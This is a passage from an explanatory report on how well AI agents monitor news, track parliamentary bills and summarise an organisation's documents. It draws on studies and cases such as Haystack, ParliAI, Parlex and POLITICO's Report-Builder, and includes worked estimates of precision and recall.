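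Press offices care most about that last feature, because an article may praise the charity and attack the health minister, and a client wants to know who was praised and who was attacked. The comparison also shows which output was better but not whether either was right, so a tie may mean that both were equally wrong. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with the majority of three experts in 77.5 percent of 2,000 comparisons.

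A small organisation can estimate its agent's recall without reading everything by running a keyword search alongside it for a month. Suppose the keyword search finds 30 relevant articles, the agent finds 24, and 20 are on both lists. The agent found 20 of the 30 keyword results, so its recall is roughly 67 percent. The true total is then about 24 divided by 0.67, or 36, which means both methods probably missed two relevant articles. The estimate assumes that the two methods miss articles independently. It will be too optimistic if both tend to miss the same hard-to-find articles, and it can't cover articles that nobody collected.

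### Haystack: a reporter at every stage

BBC Eye, the BBC's investigative documentary unit, used agents to classify social media posts in an investigation of Russian nationalist groups. Its system, Haystack, gathered 10,000 posts from more than ten groups and made 55,000 assessments of them, each checking for a particular signal, such as an anti-migrant raid or an expression of violence against a minority. GIJN's *Building a Multi-Agent AI System*, first published in June 2026, is the team's own account of the system.

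A supervisor agent passes the reporter's request to other agents. One fetches posts, another assesses their text and images, and a third turns plain-language questions into database queries. At first the supervisor did not reliably follow the reporter's directions. The developers gave it examples of correct behaviour and had it ask for clarification when a request was unclear.

The team decided against a version that would collect, assess and analyse posts from one long prompt. When a reporter gave instructions at each stage, and chose which posts to assess and how many, the models guessed less and were less likely to take the research in a direction nobody wanted. The journalists also wanted to keep oversight of the agents' decisions. A daily monitor can't stop for a reporter's instructions at every stage, but the charity could have a person help settle the wording of each question, using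 a few hundred old articles, before letting the agent run unattended.

Reporters first asked whether a post contained raids and offered four labels: definitely, probably, probably not and definitely not. They got more precise leads when they used yes, no and not sure instead. The account's only explanation is that ambiguity hurt. A likely reason is that nobody had defined the line between "definitely" and "probably", so the model applied them inconsistently from post to post. "Not sure" also marks the posts that a person should read.

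Haystack stored every assessment in a database with the model's stated reasoning, and the team reviewed both and adjusted the prompts. The stated reasoning is also generated text and may not be what produced the label, but it can expose a misreading, such as treating a football club's away trip as a "raid". Once the journalists trusted the system, they ran it on more posts and found hundreds of leads, which team members checked by hand against the evidence.

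The account gives no error rate. Checking the leads by hand gives an idea of precision but not of recall. The lack of an error rate hardly matters for finding stories, since a reporter drops a false lead after reading it and a missed one leaves her no worse off than she would be without the tool. It matters much more for counting, and BBC Eye also used Haystack to begin quantifying what the groups did.

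If 500 of the 10,000 posts describe a raid, a model that correctly flags 400 of them and wrongly flags 3 percent of the other 9,500 will count 685 such posts, 37 percent too many. Nguyen and colleagues told New York Times reporters not to trust any statistical claim from the agent and to check everything else against the cited documents.

BBC Eye's main comparative finding was that one group, Russkaya Obshina, "appeared" to have the most prolific presence on the ground. A ranking can be right even when the totals are wrong, as long as the errors affect every group about equally. But the errors may be unequal, because a group that uses coded language will seem less active than one that boasts. A Russian speaker could have checked how far to trust the numbers by reading a few hundred posts drawn at random from every label.

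Haystack was good at detecting coded language, including terms for migrant workers such as "visiting specialist" and "workaholics", which the team's Russian experts then confirmed. A keyword search for "migrant" would miss both. With sarcasm, the keywords are present but the meaning is reversed. A model that read "Wonderful news, another school loses its nurse" literally would count it as favourable coverage.

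### Summarising who said what

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports one of the largest tests of how AI handles news, but it tested chat assistants that answered questions rather than monitoring agents. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the test with the BBC and published the results in October 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. Journalists from those broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers.

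Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, followed by accuracy at 20 percent and missing context at 14 percent. Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure, with problems in 72 percent of its answers against 24 percent or less for each of the others. Among answers with direct quotations, 12 percent had a significant problem with the quotations, some of which appeared in no source.

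The 45 percent figure comes from assistants that had to find their own sources, so it is not the error rate of a media monitor. A monitor starts from an article it has already collected, and ordinary code can attach the link. The raters also worked for publishers that object to how AI companies use their material, and the report calls for regulators to act. The models are old, too, with ChatGPT running on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. Even then, the share of answers with significant problems on the BBC's own questions had already fallen to 37 percent, from 51 percent in a similar BBC test six months earlier.

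A newer round of the research would be more useful, but none seems to have followed. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures.

In a different test in 2026, NPR and the rating firm NewsGuard put 30 questions built on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots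 would handle foreign propaganda*). These results are more encouraging, but each question again pointed directly to the false claim. A monitor has to notice the claim unprompted among thousands of articles, some of which may have been written to mislead it.

The EBU report's examples are its most useful part for a monitoring team, because several show AI assistants misreading sources, and a monitoring agent has to read sources too. Asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history, which was a Czech politician's opinion in an interview. Asked about American tariffs, Copilot repeated the White House's explanation as though it were undisputed. Gemini answered a serious question about Elon Musk with lines from a satirical radio programme. In each case the words came from a real source, but the answer didn't make clear who had said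 them or whether they were serious. If every line of the charity's summary has to name the speaker, the outlet and the date, a missing speaker is easy to spot.

Assistants also make mistakes with facts that change over time. All four struggled with the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, and Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death. A media monitor that groups articles into stories could make this worse, because the model has to write a single paragraph from articles that give both provisional and later, revised figures.

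Quality also seems to vary by language. The share of answers with significant problems ranged from 26 percent at one broadcaster to 67 percent at another. The EBU warns against ranking languages by these figures, because each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers and some raters may have been stricter. The assistants also left out links to their sources less often in English than in other languages, a difference that doesn't depend on the raters' judgement. An organisation that follows the press in several languages should therefore measure precision and recall in each one, since a good average may hide a language in which the agent finds very little.

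### When to send an alert

An alert interrupts someone, so a false alarm is more disruptive there than in a daily summary. When important items are rare, even a low error rate can produce more false alerts than correct ones. Say the charity's agent reads 2,000 articles a day, of which 10 deserve an alert. If it catches 9 of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it sends 29 alerts, 20 of them false. A stricter threshold might cut the false alerts to 4 but catch only 6 of the 10 important articles.

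Many alerts depend on volume instead, for example ten articles on a topic within an hour. A single agency report can set off such a rule when many outlets reprint it, so the rule should count all copies of a story as one. But a local paper's exclusive about a school that has lost its nurse is only one article, and a volume rule won't flag it until other papers follow, when the charity has already lost its head start. The charity needs a second rule that sends an alert for a single article if the subject is important enough.

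Thresholds like these improve only if readers report errors. Nguyen and colleagues tuned their duplicate threshold by hand as reporters commented on the agent's answers. Maltezos and colleagues received few comments on TeleFlash. They invited more than thirty journalists and eleven joined, but those who opened the daily reports mostly read them without commenting, even though they had a channel and a survey for feedback. The charity has four readers and could do better by asking one of them each week for one false alarm and one story that the agent should have caught.

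## How well do agents track legislation and parliamentary debate?

Parliaments, unlike newspapers, publish official lists of their bills and transcripts of their debates, so anyone can check a tracking agent against a nearly complete record. Good tracking means finding every relevant item, identifying each bill's current version and stage, comparing texts, and attributing words to the right speaker. Two British systems, both fixed pipelines rather than agents, have enough public documentation to examine in detail. ParliAI collects mentions of the Office for National Statistics (ONS), and Parlex searches and summarises debates for civil servants.

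### Versions and stages

The UK Parliament reprints a bill after a committee amends it, and again when it passes from one House to the other. New clauses change the numbering of later ones, so the duty to measure air pollution that the charity's agent found in clause 41 may be in clause 43 a month later. An email that still cites clause 41 then directs the policy team to a different provision, even if it quotes the right words.

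An agent can also find the right text of a bill but get its stage wrong. "Passed" may mean that a bill has passed one House or both. A bill that has become law may not be in force yet, because many provisions start only on a date that a minister chooses later. Most bills that run out of time at the end of a session lapse, but their texts stay online and look like those of bills still under consideration, so an agent that reads only the text has to guess the bill's stage.

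Rey (2026), in *From Shadow to Institutional AI*, argues that a bill's status should come from the chamber's own record, not from an outside chatbot's guess at what "in committee" means. She writes for a newsletter of the POPVOX Foundation, which promotes AI systems of this kind for parliaments, but her argument here is strong regardless of that connection. The charity's software can copy the stage, version label and date from the parliament's database into the email, so the model cannot get them wrong. The database may be a few hours behind, so the email should also give the time of the query.

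The same idea works for laws already in force. Liu and colleagues describe legal agents that check a law's jurisdiction and date before they answer, and a proposal for "point-in-time" retrieval, which fetches a text as it stood on a chosen day.

Version and stage errors are easy to measure. The charity could ask its agent for the current version and stage of 50 bills and have code compare the answers with the database. The test requires no judgement about relevance and takes minutes to repeat when the supplier changes the model.

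### Comparing texts

Ordinary code should make the first comparison between two versions of a bill. It marks every word that differs, so it will always catch "may" becoming "must", which a model reading two long bills could overlook. But it marks a corrected cross-reference as prominently as a new legal duty, and if a committee moves a clause, the code reports a deletion in one place and an insertion in another. Once the code has listed the differences, a model can sort them by importance and explain them.

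Proposed amendments are harder to follow because they are written as instructions, such as "page 30, line 12, leave out 'may' and insert 'must'". These make sense only alongside the exact version of the bill they refer to, and applying them to another version may change the wrong line.

Several parliaments have designed software for this work. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the worldwide organisation of national parliaments, has collected such designs in *Use cases for AI in parliaments* (2025). Italy's Senate contributed a system that applies an approved amendment to a law and shows the old and new texts side by side. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies contributed one that groups the amendments to a bill by meaning. The entries describe how a system should work, so they show what parliaments want, but not how accurate the software is.

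### Who said it

Transcripts name the speaker of each contribution, and code can copy the name along with the text. Attribution is harder within a contribution, because members quote opponents to disagree with them, read out letters from constituents, and ask questions that contain assumptions.

In October 2025, an MP asked the government what data it had used to train Parlex "on forecasting parliamentary reactions". The minister replied that Parlex was not a newly trained model and did not involve a new forecasting system (Murray, 2025, *Government*). A summary that read "the government has trained Parlex to forecast parliamentary reactions" would attribute the MP's assumption to the minister, even though every word of it came from the official record.

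### Why a missed bill costs more than an irrelevant one

A charity's policy officer can dismiss an irrelevant bill in a minute. If the agent misses a relevant one, she may not hear of it until after the committee's deadline for written evidence, or until the new duty has become law. Suppose, for illustration, that a false alarm takes her one minute and a missed bill creates ten hours of extra work for the charity. Finding more relevant bills would then save the charity time as long as each one came with fewer than 600 extra false alarms.

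In practice it would have to stop well short of 600, because people who receive mostly irrelevant items stop reading them carefully and may miss a relevant bill among them. False items also matter more when someone acts on them without reading the original. A minister who answers a criticism that nobody made may suffer more from that one false item than from several omissions.

### How ParliAI works

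ONS Data Science Campus' *ParliAI* describes a daily pipeline in which code collects new debates and written questions from TheyWorkForYou, a website where the charity mySociety republishes parliamentary transcripts. The site covers both Houses at Westminster and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The code then keeps only contributions that contain "ONS" or "Office for National Statistics".

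Each contribution that passes the filter goes to a language model in chunks of up to 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). That is roughly 15,000 English words, or nearly two hours of speech, so almost every contribution fits into one chunk. When a contribution is longer, neighbouring chunks share 4,000 tokens so that a mention near the boundary keeps its context. Because of this overlap, the model may report the same mention twice.

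The model finds each mention, selects as much of the surrounding speech as a reader needs, and returns the passage word for word. Code places the passages in a template with links to the speaker and the full debate, and a government email service sends the report.

To prevent misquotation, the developers gave the model the whole contribution rather than isolated sentences and instructed it to extract sentences verbatim. They were also still developing a check that would search the original text for the model's output. This would catch any changed or invented word, but not a misleading cut. For example, suppose a speaker said, "The minister says the ONS figures prove him right. They do no such thing." Quoting only the first sentence would pass the check but reverse the speaker's meaning.

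Code alone could find every sentence that names the ONS, but the developers used a model because speakers often refer to a subject before or after they name it, and the model can keep those sentences too. That is a good reason to let a model choose where an extract begins and ends. The model could then return only the numbers of the first and last sentences and let code copy the text, which would prevent misquotation.

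The keyword filter limits which references the model can find. The developers say that ParliAI captures implicit references as well as explicit ones, but the model receives only contributions that name the ONS at least once. If one member cites ONS figures and the next replies that "those figures are out of date", the filter removes the reply. It also removes a speech that quotes the inflation rate without naming its source.

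### The test of April 2024

ONS staff who used the reports compared ParliAI with the office's earlier method over two weeks in April 2024. ParliAI used Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemma 1.0, which are now several generations old, so the results show what a simple pipeline could do at the time.

| Measure | ParliAI | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions reported that were relevant | 100% | 7% |
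| Spoken contributions reported that were relevant | 100% | 13% |
| Written questions missed that the other method found | 1 | 3 |
| Spoken contributions missed that the other method found | 1 | 7 |

With the earlier method, staff had to read about 14 written questions to find one that mattered. ParliAI removed that work and also missed fewer items, so it improved both precision and recall in this test.

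However, the task suits a keyword filter unusually well, because the ONS wanted to know when politicians mentioned it, and a contribution that contains its name is nearly always relevant. A filter for a subject such as "air quality" could miss contributions about smog, exhaust fumes or children's asthma. In the aiXplain test of news monitoring, which covered broader topics, keywords alone reached an average precision of only 39 percent.

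The test also lasted only two weeks, and ONS Data Science Campus did not publish how many items each method found. If ParliAI reported 30 items, for example, it would have had about a one in five chance of producing no false positives even if its true precision were 95 percent.

The evidence is weaker on recall. The users had no independent list of all the relevant items, so they counted a miss only when the other method had found the item. The results leave out any item that both methods missed.

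### Estimating what both lists missed

Comparing a news agent's results with a keyword search, as suggested above, is one use of a general method for estimating how many items appear on neither of two separate lists. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, then check what share of the next catch is marked.

For bills, let n₁ be the number of relevant items on the first list, n₂ the number on the second, m the number on both, and N the unknown total. If the two methods find items independently, the first method should find the same share of the second list as it does of everything:

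m / n₂ = n₁ / N, and so N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The estimated total number of relevant bills is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap. In an invented example, the charity's agent finds 40 relevant bills in a year, an intern who reads the parliament's official list finds 30, and 24 of these are the same bills. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24, or 50. Together they found 46 different bills (40 + 30 − 24), so both missed about four. The agent's recall is about 80 percent and the intern's about 60 percent.

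The number of missing items can also be calculated directly, as the number found only by the first method times the number found only by the second, divided by the number found by both. Here that is 16 × 6 / 24, which is again 4.

In the ONS test, ParliAI alone found seven spoken contributions and the earlier method alone found one. The number that both missed can be estimated by multiplying these two figures and dividing by the number that both found, which the ONS test does not provide. If both methods had found seven others, the estimate would be one missed contribution, and if they had found 35 others, it would be 0.2. The estimate can't be calculated without this overlap, which is a good reason for anyone running such a test to publish it.

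The estimate is reliable only if the agent and the intern miss bills independently of each other. If the parliament had also published ten relevant bills whose titles and descriptions didn't suggest a link to health, and both had skipped them, the counts would be the same and the formula would still give 50. The true total would be 60, and the agent's recall would be 67 percent instead of 80. In the ONS test, both methods may have depended on politicians naming the office, in which case both would have missed speeches that used its figures without naming it.

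The formula can also overestimate the total. If the agent covers mainly bills and the intern mainly debates, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be far too high. A small overlap also makes the estimate unstable. Lists of 10 and 9 items with three in common give a total of 30, but with two in common they give 45. Whoever does the count has to remove irrelevant items from both lists first, because an irrelevant item on one list rarely matches anything on the other and so raises the estimate.

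For these reasons, the second list should come from a method that fails in different ways, not from a second run of the same agent. Having a person read the full texts is better but slow. The parliament's own subject labels may be a good compromise where they exist. The IPU collection includes designs from Italy, Brazil and the European Parliament for labelling texts by subject automatically, several of which use EuroVoc, the EU's standard list of subject terms. But if a language model assigns the labels, they may share some of the agent's blind spots.

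### How Parlex works

Parlex was a broader tool than ParliAI. *Parlex*, the official record that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in December 2025, describes a search system with optional AI summaries. Each day the software collected new parliamentary documents and stored an embedding of their text, a list of numbers representing its meaning. When a civil servant typed a query, the software embedded it and returned the documents with the closest embeddings. GPT-4o could then summarise the results with citations. Users could also subscribe to topics and receive a daily summary of what Parliament had done.

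Searching by meaning avoids the main weakness of ParliAI's filter. A search for "air quality" can find a speech about exhaust fumes outside a school even if the speaker never uses the phrase. But the technique ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to the query and returns the top ones, up to a set number, whether or not they are relevant. If the limit were 20 and 35 speeches were relevant, the user would miss at least 15. That hardly matters to someone who wants a few good quotations for a briefing, but a user who needs every mention has to add a keyword search or read much further down the ranking.

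Code can test whether one of ParliAI's extracts appears in the transcript, but these summaries are new text, so someone has to read the source to see whether they are faithful. DSIT left that check to the pilot's roughly 400 registered users. The software put a pink border around AI-generated text, linked to the original records, and came with guidance never to treat a summary as definitive.

DSIT published no performance figures. It listed regular checks of search accuracy with test queries among its safeguards, but under model performance in the record, it wrote only that user research and evaluation were under way. The only published measure is of speed, and it comes from interviews with three users reported on the government's project page *Parlex*. Researching a parliamentarian took one to three minutes with the tool, and the users estimated that it would have taken 30 to 60 minutes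 without it. Three people's estimates are weak evidence of time saved, and they don't show whether the faster research was as good.

### Conflicting accounts of Parlex

A tracking tool can't find what its database doesn't contain, so users need to know exactly what it covers. The official accounts of Parlex differ on what its database covers.

| Account | Data it names |
|---|---|
| DSIT, description of the tool | Debates, legislation, case law and parliamentary questions |
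| DSIT, list of data sources | Debates from 2020, written questions from 2014, details of members |
| Murray, October 2025 | Debates, parliamentary questions and select committee materials |

A civil servant who searched for court cases on school air pollution and found none could have concluded that none existed, but the tool may not have held any case law. A search for a speech from 2018 could have failed for a similar reason. When an agent finds nothing, it should therefore always state which sources it searched and how far back they go.

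The accounts also differ on forecasting. DSIT wrote that it did not intend Parlex to predict the outcome of bills, policies or elections, which fits Murray's answer. But the project page has the heading "Forecasting parliamentary reaction through past debate analysis" and a promise to help officials determine whether a policy will meet significant opposition. Distinguishing between gauging the mood of Parliament and predicting a vote could reconcile the two, but a busy official may not notice the difference.

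Retrieval and forecasting need quite different evidence. A user could check a claim from Parlex that a member had criticised school nursing cuts in March by opening the debate. If Parlex suggested that Parliament would oppose a new policy, the user could check only the past speeches behind the suggestion. Many members vote without ever speaking on a subject, and party managers influence votes in ways that debates do not record. Some researchers build agents to forecast votes, and Liu and colleagues cite one system in which models simulate legislators. But a forecasting tool would have to be tested on votes held after it made its forecasts, and the published material on Parlex contains no such test.

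### Is Parlex still in use?

Murray wrote to a parliamentary committee that DSIT had ended Parlex and several other internal pilots (Global Government Forum, *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul*, 2026). He said the pilots had shown that AI could improve efficiency, but that more modern and widely available platforms had since superseded several of them.

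Other government pages gave a different impression for months afterwards. *Building better government*, as archived in July 2026, still presented Parlex as a current tool with more than 700 active users and a rollout to the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office. In September, the project page still described it as in early-stage user testing. The letter is better evidence because it reports a specific decision by the minister responsible, while old project pages often stay online unchanged.

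An agent asked about Parlex could easily report wrongly that the tool is active, just as an agent might report a dead bill as live. Official pages describe Parlex as active, so even a faithful summary of them would be wrong. Recording a date for every source helps only if it is the date of the information, because a web archive may have captured an old page last week.

Part of the Parlex team's work survives as Parliament MCP, a connector the team released that lets other language models search the official record of debates. Lex, from the same government team, does this for legislation and holds 1.5 million sections of law and 63,000 court cases. An organisation can connect either to an agent as a tool, so that the model, rather than the programmers, chooses what to look up and in what order. ParliAI's results therefore can't be assumed to apply to such an agent, which might follow a reference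 that a fixed filter would miss or might stop searching too soon.

### How many parliaments use AI

The IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026) gives a preliminary survey figure of 88 percent for parliaments that report using AI. The survey's final report appeared in November and, according to Rey (2026) in *Governance, Data, Technology*, covers 118 chambers in 89 countries. The figure is a poor guide to how many parliaments track bills with AI, because "using AI" can mean anything from automatic subtitles to drafting, and chambers interested in technology may have been more willing to answer.

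COSAC (2026), the conference of the EU parliaments' committees on European affairs, surveyed parliaments in the European Union about their use of AI and received 36 responses early in the year. Eighteen parliaments or chambers used AI to draft or summarise documents, 16 for research or finding information, and 14 for translation or multilingual access. Seventeen used commercial or other outside tools and 12 had built their own, though some may have done both. Twenty-six named accuracy or reliability as a main challenge, more than named data protection, legal concerns or cost. Most reported benefits, and 24 said that AI saved time in drafting or research.

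Agents are still new, but the IPU reports that some parliaments are already trying them. It also reports that staff and members in many parliaments use AI tools their institutions have not approved. At an IPU meeting in Rome in May 2026, one parliament said that two weeks earlier a supplier had switched off the model it relied on. Its staff had to find, test and validate a replacement at short notice.

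## Can an agent summarise an organisation's own documents faithfully?

When agents summarise an organisation's documents, their reports often contain statements that the cited documents don't support, even when the documents are accurate. Researchers have measured this mainly in agents that search the open web, though agents that read private files go through much the same steps. Most organisations also have no official record of which versions of their minutes, drafts and case files are current, like the database a parliament keeps for its bills.

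### How a fact changes on its way into a report

An agent that answers a question from a large collection of documents usually splits the question into smaller ones, retrieves passages for each, takes notes, merges the notes, writes the report and attaches citations. Some systems give these steps to different agents, with a lead agent that hands out the work and assembles the result. In either design, most steps work from the previous step's output rather than the original documents, so a word that a note leaves out is lost to every later step.

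In an invented example, a new trustee asks the health charity's agent what the charity has done about school nursing and what it cost. The minutes of a March 2024 board meeting include the sentence "The board agreed in principle to fund nurses in up to four schools, subject to a grant from the council." The council refused the grant, and the charity never hired any nurses.

| Step | What the agent produces | What has changed |
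|---|---|---|
| Split the question | "Which school nursing projects did the charity fund?" and "What did they cost?" | The question now assumes that there were projects |
| Retrieve passages | "The board agreed in principle to fund nurses in up to four schools" | The passage ends before the condition about the grant |
| Take notes | "Board agreed to fund nurses in four schools (minutes, March 2024)" | "In principle" and "up to" have gone |
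| Merge notes | "Four schools, £60,000 (minutes, March 2024)" | The cost comes from a draft budget, but the reference to the budget has gone |
| Write the report | "In 2024 the charity funded nurses in four schools at a cost of £60,000" | A conditional plan has become a completed project |
| Attach citations | A link to the March 2024 minutes | The link works, but the minutes contain no cost and record no spending |

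Each change is small, and people make several of them when summarising. The retrieval error is the easiest to overlook because the retrieved passage matches the source word for word. Search software often splits documents into short passages, which can separate a statement from its condition. Board minutes are short enough for the agent to read whole, which would prevent that error but none of the others.

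### POLITICO's Report-Builder

In March 2025, the politics and policy news organisation POLITICO launched the Capitol AI Report-Builder, a tool that wrote reports from POLITICO's archive for subscribers to its premium service, POLITICO Pro. POLITICO developed it with the company Capitol AI. The reports were about 500 words long, with headlines and citations to articles by named journalists. Public accounts of the dispute that followed don't establish whether the model chose its own steps, so the tool may have been a fixed pipeline rather than an agent.

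Journalists at POLITICO soon found serious errors. *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025) reports that one of them asked the tool what two groups that do not exist, the "Basket Weavers Guild" and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers", were lobbying Congress about. In a paragraph that ended with a citation, the tool said the guild was worried about a data privacy proposal in a House committee. It also said the plumbers supported a bill to let workers deduct tips from their taxable income.

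The bill on tips was real. The tool probably retrieved articles related to the question and attributed their contents to the invented organisations. A search engine might have returned the same articles, but the reader would have seen that none of them mentioned basket weavers.

Another report said Indiana Republicans were considering new abortion restrictions in view of the "potential overturning" of Roe v. Wade, the Supreme Court decision that had established a constitutional right to abortion. The court had overturned Roe in 2022, and POLITICO had broken the news in advance. A POLITICO article from that spring could have supported the sentence almost word for word and been accurate when it was published, but the sentence was not accurate as a description of 2025.

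Landymore writes in *Politico's Owner Is Embarrassing Its Journalists With Garbled AI Slop* that the chair of the journalists' union asked the tool for a report on the effects of President Biden's oil policies. She said every policy in the answer was one of President Trump's. These examples show that the tool could fail badly, but not how often it did, because the journalists were looking for errors and at least one question was a deliberate trap.

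The union also objected to an earlier tool, Live Summaries, which put AI-written summaries on POLITICO's homepage during the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate. In a statement on the day of the hearing, PEN Guild (2025) alleged that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which POLITICO's style rules forbid, and attributed political actions to the wrong people. It also said POLITICO removed the errors without following its normal corrections procedure.

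### The arbitration

The PEN Guild, the union for journalists at POLITICO and its sister publication E&E News, took the dispute over both tools to an arbitrator. Its contract, ratified by members in 2024, required 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before POLITICO introduced AI tools that would materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. The contract also covered AI that assists with newsgathering, which included the "collection, organization, recording or maintenance of information". Techdirt's *Politico Management Insists “AI” Shouldn’t Be Held To Any Sort Of Human* quotes the clause, which required such use to follow POLITICO's ethical standards and "involve human oversight".

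POLITICO told Tani that subscribers had requested customisable summaries more than any other feature and were thrilled with the early results. Its leaders compared Report-Builder to a search engine for existing articles and said it did not replace journalists. The tool carried a warning that it was a beta test, and POLITICO's product team corrected some of the errors that staff reported, including the one about Roe v. Wade.

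At the hearing in July 2025, deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz argued that newsroom standards did not apply to Report-Builder because it sat "outside the newsroom". Product and engineering staff had built it, and editors didn't review its reports. *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) relays the testimony from the journalism site Nieman Lab. Asked whether he would publish some of the flawed output as articles, Schatz said no, because it did "not reflect reality". He also said that such a report was "not an article".

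Schatz had a point, since people should expect less from a test version of a tool than from a finished article. But the reports carried POLITICO's name and cited its journalists' work, which encouraged subscribers to trust them. Schatz also treated the lack of editorial review as a reason for lower standards, but publishers need to take the most care with text that no editor has reviewed.

The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. According to PEN Guild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that POLITICO had launched both tools without the required notice, bargaining or human oversight. Report-Builder had produced "glaring errors" and misinterpretations that no editor had reviewed. Live Summaries had appeared at the top of the homepage without human editing, and POLITICO had left factual errors uncorrected. The arbitrator wrote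 that AI used in this way "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

The testimony about Live Summaries differed slightly. MediaPost's *AI Fail* reports that a second tool, LETO, also put errors on the homepage, and that it was under editorial control but worked so fast that editors could barely keep up. If LETO produced Live Summaries, the two accounts are compatible, because editors can't review text that changes before they have read it.

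The public account of the findings comes mainly from the union, which won the case. Ponsford (2025), in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*, also relies on the union for the findings. But he prints the full statement that POLITICO's chief executive and global editor-in-chief sent to staff, in which they don't dispute any of the findings. They said they respected the decision and would honour the contract, but that POLITICO had to adapt quickly as AI changed how people find news.

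In May 2026 POLITICO agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, the PEN Guild union announced in *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The ruling concerned a contract, so POLITICO would have lost on notice and bargaining even if the tools had made no errors. For anyone planning a similar tool, the errors are more useful to study than the ruling. Report-Builder drew on an archive that POLITICO's journalists had written and edited, but nobody had edited the new sentences it produced.

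In November 2026 POLITICO began testing another way of opening its archive to AI. Its new connector lets a small group of energy subscribers use its reporting inside Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, according to Editor and Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools*. The subscriber's own assistant now writes the summary, so the subscriber has more responsibility for checking it.

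### Three ways a citation can fail

Readers usually rely on citations to check a report, but a citation can fail in three ways, and each needs a different check.

| Failure | Example at the charity | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A report cites the minutes of a meeting that never took place | Code looks for the file |
| The source exists but does not support the claim | A report cites the March 2024 minutes as evidence that the charity funded nurses | A person or a model compares the claim with the source |
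| The agent dropped or swapped the citation for a supported claim | The £60,000 estimate comes from the draft budget, but the link leads to the minutes | Someone traces the claim through the agent's notes |

When a linked document doesn't support a sentence, the reader can't tell from that document alone whether the citation was swapped or the claim was invented. Whoever corrects the report needs to know which happened, because a swapped citation needs a new link, while an invented claim has to be removed. This is much easier to work out if the system has recorded which passage each claim came from.

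### Sources that do not exist

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested about 23,000 web links from two commercial research agents and eight commercial models with a search function. They looked for each failed link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy.

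Depending on the system, 5 to 18 percent of links failed, and 3 to 13 percent had probably never existed. Some of the links counted as invented may have led to real pages that the archive never saved. But the researchers also left out pages that blocked automated visitors, and a few of those may have been dead.

The study gives little reason to think that research agents in general invent a larger share of their links than search models do. The two agents together invented 10.7 percent of their links, against 4.8 percent for the search models, but Google's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links and invented 13.3 percent of them. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5 percent, a smaller share than most of the search models.

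In a second test, on questions from 32 academic and professional fields, 17 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed in healthcare and medicine, compared with 4 percent in mathematics. A health charity could therefore see a higher share of broken links than the overall average.

Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that checks links and let them correct their own citations on 435 questions. The share of confirmed broken links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker could not classify another 10 to 20 percent of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, also used the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had already rejected.

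The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may invent fewer links. Invented references have still reached published government papers. They are easier to prevent when an agent cites an organisation's own files, because software can keep a complete list of the documents and reject a citation to anything that is not on the list or that the agent did not open during the run. Neither check would have caught the error in the charity's report, which cited real minutes that the agent had read.

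### Sources that do not support the claim

A working link is weak evidence that the source supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) extracted the citations from research reports, retrieved the cited pages and checked whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. Among the strongest models, more than 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent led to relevant content, but the source supported the claim in only 39 to 77 percent of cases, depending on the model. A reader who clicks on a link and sees an article on the right subject may well stop without checking whether it supports the claim.

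More searching made the citations worse. Increasing the number of tool calls from 2 to 150 reduced factual accuracy by about 42 percent on average across two leading models. This may be because an agent with more material has more chances to confuse one source with another. Telling the charity's agent to "search thoroughly" could therefore produce a longer list of sources but a less accurate report.

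In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues at the bank JPMorganChase had four commercial research agents write investor reports on 25 large American companies, in the format that professional analysts use. One model then extracted the claims, and other models compared each claim with its cited source. The table gives the results for one of the two report formats, along with citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench, a more general test.

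| Agent | Investment claims supported | Not in the cited source | Could not be checked | Citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% | 78.0% |
| Perplexity | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% | 90.2% |
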